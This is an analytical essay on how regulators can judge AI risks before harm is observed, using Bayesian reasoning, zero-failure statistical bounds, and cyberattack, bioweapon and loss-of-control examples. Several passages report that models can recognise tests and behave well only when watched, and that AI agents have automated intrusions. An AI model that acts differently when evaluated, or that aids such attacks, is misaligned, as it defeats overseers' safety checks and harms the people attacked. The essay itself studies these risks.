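# Governing AI Risk Before Harm Has Been Observed

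## The problem of regulating a harm that has not happened

Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) often have to judge a risk before anyone has seen the harm it would do. Researchers can test what an AI system can do, and some of the capabilities they find would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The harm may not have occurred yet, or it may have occurred unnoticed. A government then has to decide how much the lack of disasters should reassure it, and whether to spend money or restrict a useful technology because of a danger that so far appears only in test results and forecasts.

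Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on computer security, faced such a decision when it launched its annual report on 3 November 2026. Software makers were fixing flaws unusually fast, in part because AI tools were helping to find them. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Attackers can also use AI to find such flaws, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploit them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record. Richard Horne, the agency's head, still warned that the next few months could well bring an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents.

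The NCSC chose to prepare organisations such as hospitals and supermarkets for attacks that may not come. Since May it had advised them, in a post titled *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, to get ready for a surge of urgent software updates. In November Horne criticised organisations that keep obsolete systems running and put off upgrades to save money. The agency also announced a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. If the attacks don't come, part of that money will have bought little, although old weaknesses need fixing whether or not AI finds them.

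Three weeks later, on 24 November, the agency said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements concern different things, so they do not quite contradict each other. The 3 November statement was about whether exploitation had kept pace with the flood of newly found flaws, while the later one was about attackers using AI to exploit familiar kinds of weakness. Still, the rise had already begun when the agency launched its annual report. A record can show little harm because reports have not come in yet, or because people are counting something slightly different from the harm they fear.

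### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the NCSC's predicament the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve fast, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society open to serious harm. The report is the second in a series that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report aims to help policymakers with the dilemma but makes no policy recommendations.

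Evidence of capability comes sooner than evidence of harm because the two are gathered differently. A capability is what a system can do when someone tries to get it to, whether or not anyone has used it that way, so a test can measure it before the system goes on sale. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. To learn how many criminals use such a system, and how much more damage they do with it, investigators need victims, forensic work and some idea of what would have happened without AI.

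Regulating early has drawbacks that are easy to underestimate. For example, some rules apply only to AI developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers, and Bengio and colleagues note that this may undermine such thresholds. A rule can also burden the wrong people. Defenders as well as attackers look for flaws in software, so a rule that makes models refuse every question about hacking would obstruct the people who repair systems.

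An attacker in that position can switch to an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot see how they use it. Open-weight models are also the clearest case for regulating before harm occurs, because nobody can recall one after release. If a regulator discovers a dangerous capability six months later, it can restrict the next model but do very little about the one already released. At the end of 2025, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that a company guards today may soon be available to anyone. Major laws usually take years to draft and bring into force.

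Waiting is also a poor strategy where the evidence may never come. A government might want to know whether a chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would risk breaking national security laws and international treaties, so researchers substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and argue about how well the results carry over. Tests of the models have also become less reliable, since models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Waiting does produce evidence about frequent and fairly small harms, because investigators can study the cases as they accumulate, but the conclusive evidence for a rare catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. There is no agreement on how much proof a regulator should demand in such a case.

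### What "no harm observed" can mean

Much of that dispute depends on terms that people use loosely. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or materially contributed to real harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused much less or none. It would be a near miss, for example, if an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) got into a hospital's network but lost access before it touched anything.

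Official uses of the term "incident" often cover more than actual harm. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines "incident reporting" to include failures and misuse that were only potentially harmful. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI "incidents and hazards", where *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) records a warning. Although an empty list would not prove that AI is safe, anyone who reads the monitor's totals as a count of injuries and losses will therefore overstate the harm.

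The incident record contains only incidents that somebody detected, attributed to AI and reported. When officials say they have observed no harm of some kind, it may be that no such harm happened, that nobody noticed it, that nobody connected it with AI, or that those who made the connection kept it private.

Often a feared harm has not occurred. That is more reassuring the more exposure there has been, meaning use or time in which the harm could have occurred. ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users to 700 million in about a year, so a year without a particular accident covers far more use at the larger figure. For a deliberate attack, though, the relevant exposure is the number of people who want to carry one out and have access to a capable model, and nobody knows that number.

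Not having observed a harm is stronger evidence of its absence when people have looked for it. AI companies that investigated influence operations run on their own models found little sign that the public widely shared the output. AI-generated material also makes up only around 1% of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading. These findings are decent evidence that AI propaganda had not spread widely around the world by the end of 2025, although the 1% includes only content that somebody recognised as AI-generated.

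Harm can go undetected because victims do not recognize it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Someone who pays a scammer using a relative's cloned voice, and never learns the truth, will not appear in any statistics. AI-driven intrusions are easier to detect for now. The NCSC describes current tools as noisy and easy to spot, but says future ones may be designed to prioritize stealth.

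It is harder to tell whether AI was involved in a computer break-in than to detect the break-in, because it looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. By one count, attacks on industrial organisations using ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, rose 87% in a year. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI probably played a limited part in the growth of such attacks, secondary to other causes, and point out that a rising count may also reflect better detection. Some attacks that relied heavily on AI will therefore not be recorded as such, while others that did not involve AI will be blamed on it because it is in the news.

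Some evidence of harm also stays hidden because the people who have it do not share it. Victims of fraud feel embarrassed, and people who find fake sexual images of themselves fear that a complaint will spread the pictures further. Developers keep private much of what they learn from internal tests of their models. Governments also keep some evidence secret. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* draws on classified intelligence as well as published material, so the NCSC may know of cases that outside researchers cannot count.

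The right remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. A law that requires companies to report incidents does nothing about incidents that nobody detected, and better detection will not lead a bank to disclose an incident that would embarrass it.

### Which harms have occurred

Whether AI has caused serious harm yet depends on the type of harm. As of December 2026, some types have thousands of victims, some have a few recent cases, and others have no known cases.

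Fraud and sexual deepfakes are well documented. Criminals have used cloned voices and faked video to impersonate executives and relatives, and some companies have lost millions in a single deception. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them. Errors by AI systems are also documented, including wrong medical diagnoses and legal briefs that cite nonexistent court cases. But there is no reliable measure of how often these harms happen or how much damage they do, since most of the evidence comes from journalists and from databases that collect individual cases.

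Intrusions carried out largely by AI agents have quickly gone from rumour to first cases. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of a break-in, and that people stepped in only for critical decisions. When Bengio and colleagues closed their review of the evidence the following month, no one had reported an attack that AI ran from start to finish. A year later, according to Martin, the NCSC was hearing from organisations "across multiple sectors" about attackers using agent software built for authorised security testing. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October 2026.

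These cases do not settle security specialists' greatest worry about AI and hacking, which is a plentiful supply of zero-days. Zero-days are software flaws that have no fix when attackers begin to use them, and they have been scarce. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew by about 400 in 2025, of which around 40 were zero-days when first exploited. In the autumn of 2026 the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new or novel, and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. So AI agents have broken into organisations faster and more cheaply than people could, but by means that defenders already understood. The agency also forecasts that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack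 on British critical infrastructure by 2028, which would be much worse than the incidents recorded so far.

No one has observed a mass-casualty attack that AI made possible, so all the evidence on this risk is indirect. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. One study found that AI models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on harmless tasks that stand in for steps towards a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they used small samples and weaker models. Some experts answer that a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and then carry out difficult procedures by hand. This is a serious argument, and written tests cannot refute it. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the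 models would help a novice build such a weapon, although nobody had shown that they would.

Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, has not been observed either. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities, but noted that the relevant abilities were improving and that experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible at all. Such judgements need frequent updating. Bengio and colleagues also found that no one had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack, and only eleven months later the NCSC described a spate of attacks by agents. An attack by agents is not the same as a fully autonomous one, but the gap had plainly narrowed.

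For harms with no recorded cases, and for more severe versions of harms with only a few, a regulator has to work out what the lack of cases shows, given how many incidents could have gone unrecorded. The regulator also has to know how far ahead anyone can project from today's measured capabilities, and so whether a harm that is not possible now will become possible in a year or two. Firm answers to either question may well come after the next models do, so the regulator has to decide what to do in the meantime.

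## When the absence of incidents counts as evidence

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong if read literally. People keep using it because it is nearly right in the common cases where nobody has looked properly or there would probably have been little to see anyway. It is the stock answer of people who fear an AI catastrophe when sceptics point out that none has happened, but it is much older than the debate about AI. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, recalls that Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction that nobody had found in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets.

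### Why a quiet period lowers the probability of a risk

The proof needs only Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after an observation. Let H be a hypothesis, such as that AI makes serious cyberattacks much more common, and let E be the observation of such an attack during the next year. Pr(H) is the probability of H today, and Pr(H | E) is its probability once E has happened. Then:

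Pr(H | E) = Pr(H) × Pr(E | H) / Pr(E)

If an attack is more probable when H is true than when it is false, the fraction is greater than one, and seeing an attack raises the probability of H. But the year may also pass without an attack. Today's probability has to be an average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

Pr(H) = Pr(E) × Pr(H | E) + Pr(no E) × Pr(H | no E)

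The current probability of H is a weighted average of its probability if an attack occurs this year and its probability if none does. So if an attack would raise the probability of H, a year without one must lower it, unless the observer was already certain of the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that advanced AI will kill everyone, gave this proof in a blog post that Econlib quotes. Sceptics about AI risk can use it as their main logical premise.

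How far the probability falls depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule is simplest in odds, where 50% is 1 to 1 and 75% is 3 to 1:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 changes nothing. A ratio of 0.1 turns even odds into 1 to 10, or about 9%.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, who has analysed the slogan in these terms, separates the question of whether something is evidence from the question of how strong it is. One of his examples is the search for fossils of intermediate species. If two living species share an ancestor, and evolution is gradual, then intermediates must have existed. If the species have separate origins, intermediates may or may not have existed. Finding an intermediate fossil therefore favours common ancestry, and failing to find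 one favours separate ancestry, but the two observations can differ enormously in strength. Suppose that intermediates had a 50% chance of existing under separate ancestry, and that palaeontologists have a 1% chance of finding a fossil of any that did exist. A find is then twice as probable under common ancestry (1% against 0.5%). Failing to find one has a probability of 99% under common ancestry and 99.5% under separate ancestry. The likelihood ratio is 0.995, so a biologist who ignores the missing fossil discards almost no evidence.

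### The medical version

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) used the slogan to criticize a habit of calling medical trials "negative". By convention, researchers call a difference between two treatments significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. When a trial found no significant difference, they often concluded that there was none, but most trials were too small to tell. Of 71 trials without a significant result published in one leading journal in 1978–9, only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

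One trial compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. With so few patients, it had a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a worthwhile one existed. The investigators still concluded that the two treatments were equally effective.

Bayes' rule supports the complaint. A test at the 5% level also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference. The octreotide trial was therefore about 95% likely to find no significant difference whether or not one existed, so the likelihood ratio was roughly 1. If the trial had been large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the ratio would have been 0.10 divided by 0.95, and someone who had thought a difference 50% likely would have lowered that to about 10% after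 a null result. Burton, writing for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane UK, says that when a large body of evidence from many patients shows no detectable difference, doctors can conclude that for practical purposes the treatment does not work.

Small trials can miss real effects, and counting how many "failed" makes this problem worse. Only five of 24 trials of streptokinase and similar clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant benefit, so doctors were slow to recognize the drugs' value. Yet the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Similar caution applies to the small early studies of chatbots and biological weapons.

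In 1995, Altman and Bland doubted that a lack of evidence could justify inaction where public health was at stake. They asked whether anyone could be comfortable with such inaction in several disputes of the time, including whether people could catch BSE, or mad cow disease, from cattle, and whether antimony in mattresses contributed to cot deaths. Seven months later, the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. In 1998, an expert inquiry found no support for the mattress theory. Both concerns had seemed to lack clear evidence in 1995. Altman and Bland advised looking for evidence against a suspected link, and looking harder the more serious the harm and the more people it might affect.

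### When an argument from ignorance is sound

Logicians call the step from "there is no evidence for it" to "it is false" an argument from ignorance, and many treat it as a fallacy. Stephens follows the logician Douglas Walton in holding that some arguments of this kind are good, provided they include the premise that if the thing were true, I would have evidence of it. In a Sherlock Holmes story, a dog does not bark on the night of a crime, and Holmes infers that the culprit was not a stranger, because the dog would have barked at a stranger.

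In practice the extra premise is hardly ever certain, so Stephens requires only that the evidence be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. That weaker condition can fail in ways that matter for AI. Someone who never looks at the snow outside a cabin will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear came by, so they learn nothing from seeing none. The same is true of a drug whose side effects nobody has studied. The condition also fails if someone does look but has a friend there who covers up bear tracks, because clean snow is then equally probable with or without a bear. Stephens therefore requires people to interpret an absence using everything they know, including how the evidence reaches them.

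By this standard Rumsfeld was wrong, since inspectors had searched for the weapons and were more likely to find signs of them if they existed. A failed search lowers the probability that the weapons existed, but the likelihood ratio determines how much, so one failed search should not necessarily have convinced anybody.

### A quiet year of cyberattacks

Suppose an analyst assigns a 50% probability to the hypothesis H that AI already gives attackers a large advantage. Suppose also that the probability of a major attack in any month is 0.10 if H is true and 0.01 if it is false. These numbers are only illustrative. The probability of a month without a major attack is then 0.90 if H is true and 0.99 if it is false. The probability of twelve such months in a row is 0.90¹², or about 0.28, if H is true and 0.99¹², or about 0.89, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.32, so the analyst's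 probability for H falls from 50% to about 24%.

That is a big change for one year, but it assumes that every major attack enters the incident record. If each attack has only a 30% chance of being recorded, the monthly probability of a recorded attack is 0.03 under H and 0.003 otherwise. An empty record is then fairly likely even if H is true, and the analyst ends up assigning H a probability of about 42%.

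| Detection probability | Chance of an empty record if H is true | Chance of an empty record if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 89% | 0.32 | 24% |
| 30% | 69% | 96% | 0.72 | 42% |
| 10% | 89% | 99% | 0.90 | 47% |

If 30% of attacks are detected, it would take about three and a half years without a recorded attack to lower the analyst's estimate to 24%. So it makes sense to ask what share of attacks would have been detected before arguing about what a quiet year means.

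A recorded attack changes the probability of H much more than a quiet month does. An attack is ten times as likely to be recorded if H is true as if it is false, whatever the detection probability, provided nobody mistakes an ordinary attack for an AI-enabled one. An analyst who put the probability of H at 24% after a quiet year would raise it to 76% after a single attack in the thirteenth month. The difference arises because attacks are rare under both hypotheses, and does not reflect a bias towards alarm.

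The starting probability matters too. After the same fully observed quiet year, someone who started at 90% would still be at 74%, and someone who started at 10% would be at about 3%. They could agree on every fact about the attacks and still want very different policies.

The calculation no longer holds if the probability of detection depends on H. Suppose AI also helps attackers hide, so investigators detect 3% of attacks if H is true and 30% if it is false. The probability of a recorded attack is then 0.003 a month in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst stays at 50% however many months pass without a recorded attack. If future attack tools are stealthier, as the NCSC thinks they may be, an absence of recorded attacks will become less informative as the tools improve. The example also assumes a constant monthly chance of an attack, although that chance may well rise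 as models become more capable.

### The sceptical argument from sixty quiet years

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, applies this kind of reasoning to the largest AI risk. El Louadi, of the University of Tunis, was answering two 2025 publications, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-written by Yudkowsky. He says that both depend on a chain of events that the mathematician I. J. Good began to describe in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2014. In this chain, a machine becomes better than human engineers at designing machines, and each version builds a better one until the process produces a superintelligence, far beyond human ability, with aims that are lethal to people.

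El Louadi argues that such a catastrophe requires sustained self-improvement, machines with their own strategic awareness, and misalignment (a mismatch between a system's aims and those of its developers) that nobody can correct. Nobody has observed any of these in sixty years, despite huge spending. He concludes that this record "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe, and that governments should turn to existing harms. The argument is sound in form, but its strength depends on whether Good's chain would have produced visible signs by November 2025.

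For most of the sixty years since Good made his claim, the absence of incidents was little evidence for or against it. His claim was about what would happen once a machine could outdo the engineers who built it, and nobody had such a machine in 1975 or 1995. An uneventful 1995 was about equally probable whether Good was right or wrong, so those decades contribute a likelihood ratio close to 1. Good also wrote that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, which is a fair reason to distrust confident dates from people who reason as he did, but it is much weaker evidence about what the machine would do if somebody built it.

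The dates in the newer forecasts had not arrived either. According to El Louadi, *AI 2027* expects superhuman AI by 2027, and his table of risks lists misaligned superintelligence as "5-10+ years" away. Someone who believed either forecast would have expected a calm 2025.

The absence of signs is evidence only if someone would have seen them. A finished superintelligence would be hard to miss, so El Louadi's count of "exactly zero instances" is solid there. The early stages would be harder to see because they would take place inside a few companies. His main evidence against them is a chart in which loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls smoothly. But he calculated that loss from the growth in computing power, using a formula from 2020, rather than plotting the measured loss of successive models. The formula makes no allowance for better research, so the curve would have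 stayed smooth even if AI had begun to speed research up.

He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

On misalignment, El Louadi writes that catastrophic failure rates have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", but cites no measurements. Falling rates would also be weaker evidence than they seem if models can recognise a test, because a model that behaves well for that reason will pass whether or not it is safe. Girit, Hariharan and Shor report in METR's *Notes*, a series from an independent group that evaluates AI models, that recent models are increasingly able to recognise tests. They had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and the models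 often told them apart by noticing that a setting looked fake or that a task was bait.

### Evidence since November 2025

El Louadi acknowledged that his finding of "no inflection point" used data through 2025 and did not rule out later acceleration. Within months, OpenAI published the measured loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a bend in February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times as fast as it had since 2022.

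METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can still see only part of what would confirm or refute El Louadi's premise.

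If AI had begun to improve AI, we would expect progress to accelerate. But acceleration is strong evidence of this only if it would be unlikely otherwise, and sceptics have offered some good alternative explanations. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that when it succeeded, the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. Discussing Anthropic's acceleration, the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), notes that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody attributed that to AI coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have made the same jump a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise places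 an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, and finds none on one of its four measures.

These explanations lower the likelihood ratio, but probably not to 1, since METR had access to internal evidence that the sceptics lacked and still thought AI was the main cause. The data support some links of Good's chain more strongly than others. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the data as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence.

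El Louadi's claim that no system improves itself without people has held up better. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, so the absence of such self-improvement is partly due to policy.

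So El Louadi was justified in becoming slightly more sceptical in 2025, but the events of 2026 have reversed at least part of that change. His case for attending to present harms does not depend on the absence of incidents, since job losses or biased systems would deserve attention even if superintelligence were certain. But his distinction between "observable" and "speculative" risks is less firm than it looks, because his leading example of an observable risk, more than 300 million jobs "at risk", is a forecast.

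### Risk claims that no quiet period could lower

*Why They Disagree (2025)* reconstructs one of the sceptics' stronger arguments, made by the investor Marc Andreessen. He holds that claims about AI destroying humanity make no testable predictions and are therefore closer to religion than to science. That is unfair to some of these claims, but it is reasonable to ask of any one of them what testable predictions it makes.

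By Bayes' rule, today's probability of H is the weighted average of its probability after a quiet period and its probability after an incident, so if quiet would leave it unchanged, an incident must too. Someone who dismisses ten quiet years therefore can't consistently treat an attack in the eleventh as vindication. Someone who is more worried by quiet, because attackers must be lying low, would have to find an attack reassuring. Quiet can be weak evidence against H even when an attack would be strong evidence for it, as in the example with 30% detection, but weak evidence adds up over the years. A person who believes in a risk should be able to say roughly how long a quiet period would have to last to change their mind.

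Some forecasters do make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. The NCSC's forecast of an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 will count against the agency's judgement if none has happened by then. *AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for people to dispute how accurate it has been. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's assessment as showing that the world is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that it overstated the length of task that AI can reliably complete by more than a hundredfold. Both could be right, since research can speed up while agents still need a lot of help.

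Anthropic defined "dramatic acceleration" in advance as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed that line, while Anthropic said that it "may imminently" do so. Further measurement could show which of them is right.

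## How much risk a record without failures can rule out

The analyst in the cyberattack example compared two precise hypotheses, a 10% and a 1% monthly chance of a major attack. Regulators rarely have such precise hypotheses. They know how long they have gone without a failure, and they want to know how large the risk could still be. Doctors have long had this problem with new operations, and engineers with aircraft software. Their standard method is simple, but it assumes that the risk stays constant from month to month, which is unlikely for AI.

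### The rule of three

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harm occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year this adds up to 0.12, and the probability that the harm occurs during the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the harm has not already occurred.

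Suppose the hazard is constant at λ a month. The probability that T months pass without the harm is then e^(−λT). A high hazard would make a long quiet period improbable, so statisticians look for the hazard at which the quiet would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T

For separate trials, such as operations, the same steps start from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and give p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 36 months without an incident, the upper bound on the hazard is 3/36, or about 0.083 a month, so this record is only just long enough to rule out an average of one incident a year.

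Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death has shown only that the risk of death is below about 3%. Eypasch and colleagues apply the rule to groups of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate when the sample is large.

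*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true rate were above it, a record without failures would have had at most a 5% chance. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because by Bayes' rule that probability also depends on which rates were plausible beforehand.

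The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes it more so. If none of ten possible complications occurred in 300 operations, the bound on each complication is 1%, and adding them up gives 10%. But none of the 300 patients had any of the complications, so the bound on having at least one of the ten is also 1%. An official who adds up the bounds for a long list of unobserved AI harms can overstate the total risk in the same way.

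### The rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated how likely an unbroken run of successes is to continue. He assumed that every possible probability of success was equally plausible before the first trial. On that assumption, after n successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2). If each month counts as a trial, then after 36 months without an incident, the chance of one in the next month is 1/38, or about 2.6%.

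Laplace's estimate is less than a third of the 8.3% from the rule of three. The two results are compatible because Laplace's rule gives an average over all the rates that could have produced the record, while the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible. An insurer would start from the average when setting a price, while a safety engineer would start from the upper bound.

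Laplace's starting point implies a 50% chance of failure on the first trial, which is an odd assumption for many risks, such as a crash on a commercial flight. Someone with good reasons to think a system is safe before it has any record should therefore expect fewer failures than Laplace's rule predicts.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a similar result for software that runs continuously. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion of a program has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for at least another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so by this reasoning, 36 months without a failure justify only even odds of another 36.

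They also use Laplace's rule to challenge claims that some way of developing software always produces highly reliable programs. If the first ten projects all succeeded, the rule gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of success. A one-in-twelve chance of failure would be unacceptable for software that controls an aircraft.

### The limits of testing

A commonly quoted target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. An observer with no prior opinion would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of running another billion without failure. If the target is a million hours and the test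 lasts only a thousand, nearly all the observer's confidence that the program will meet the target has to come from what they believed beforehand.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that costs would rarely allow more than ten copies.

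Repairing faults as they appear does not close this gap. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system in which raising the average time to the next failure from 289 to 1,054 units required increasing the total running time from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Testing finds the faults that show up often, and those that remain can be extremely rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use. Any repair may also introduce a new fault.

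Butler and Finelli found a theoretical exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the necessary tests take about 1.3 years. AI developers can likewise run a model through far more simulated conversations in a week than a tester could hold in a lifetime. But this works only if the tests resemble real use, and criminals choose their requests to get around whatever the developer has tested. Some models can also detect when they are being tested.

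In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to bound the injury rate.

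The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven about that far. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at Waymo's stated pace of over 4 million miles a week they would have passed 275 million in July. They had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, or about 0.01 per million miles, so this is not the perfect record that Kalra and Paddock imagined. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance. That is strong evidence about serious crashes, but weaker evidence about deaths alone. A single death raises the distance needed for Kalra and Paddock's claim from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

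Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could collect enough evidence before the cars went on sale to the public. Waymo collected most of its miles by carrying passengers. The company describes the figures as a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready. Most of the use that could give an AI model a long record without failures also comes after release, when the public already bears the risk.

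### Frequency and loss

A bound on how often incidents happen does not bound how much damage they do. This distinction matters little when all incidents are about equally harmful, but a great deal when a few rare ones cause most of the damage.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 99 in every 100 AI-enabled cyberattacks cost £1 million each and the other costs £10 billion. The average cost is then about £101 million, and the rare attacks account for 99% of it. Officials who studied 50 attacks would have a 61% chance of seeing no large one. In that case, they would estimate the average at £1 million, about a hundredth of the true figure, even if they measured every attack correctly.

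When there have been no attacks, officials know even less about the cost. Three years without an attack put an upper limit of about one a year on the frequency. If each attack costs £1 million, the expected loss is at most £1 million a year, but with the mixture above it could be £101 million. Officials would need 300 years without a £10 billion attack to show that such attacks happen less than once a century.

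This argument can be abused, since anyone can make an expected loss as large as they like by imagining a worse disaster. Estimates of severity therefore need their own evidence. Some of it can come from events that did not involve AI. One example is what happened to patients when a ransomware attack shut down a hospital.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, engineers also use what they know about a system's design and about similar systems. Bayes' rule can combine this knowledge with a record without failures, but it requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test begins. Few engineers could honestly supply one. They might say only that they are 80% confident the rate is below some value.

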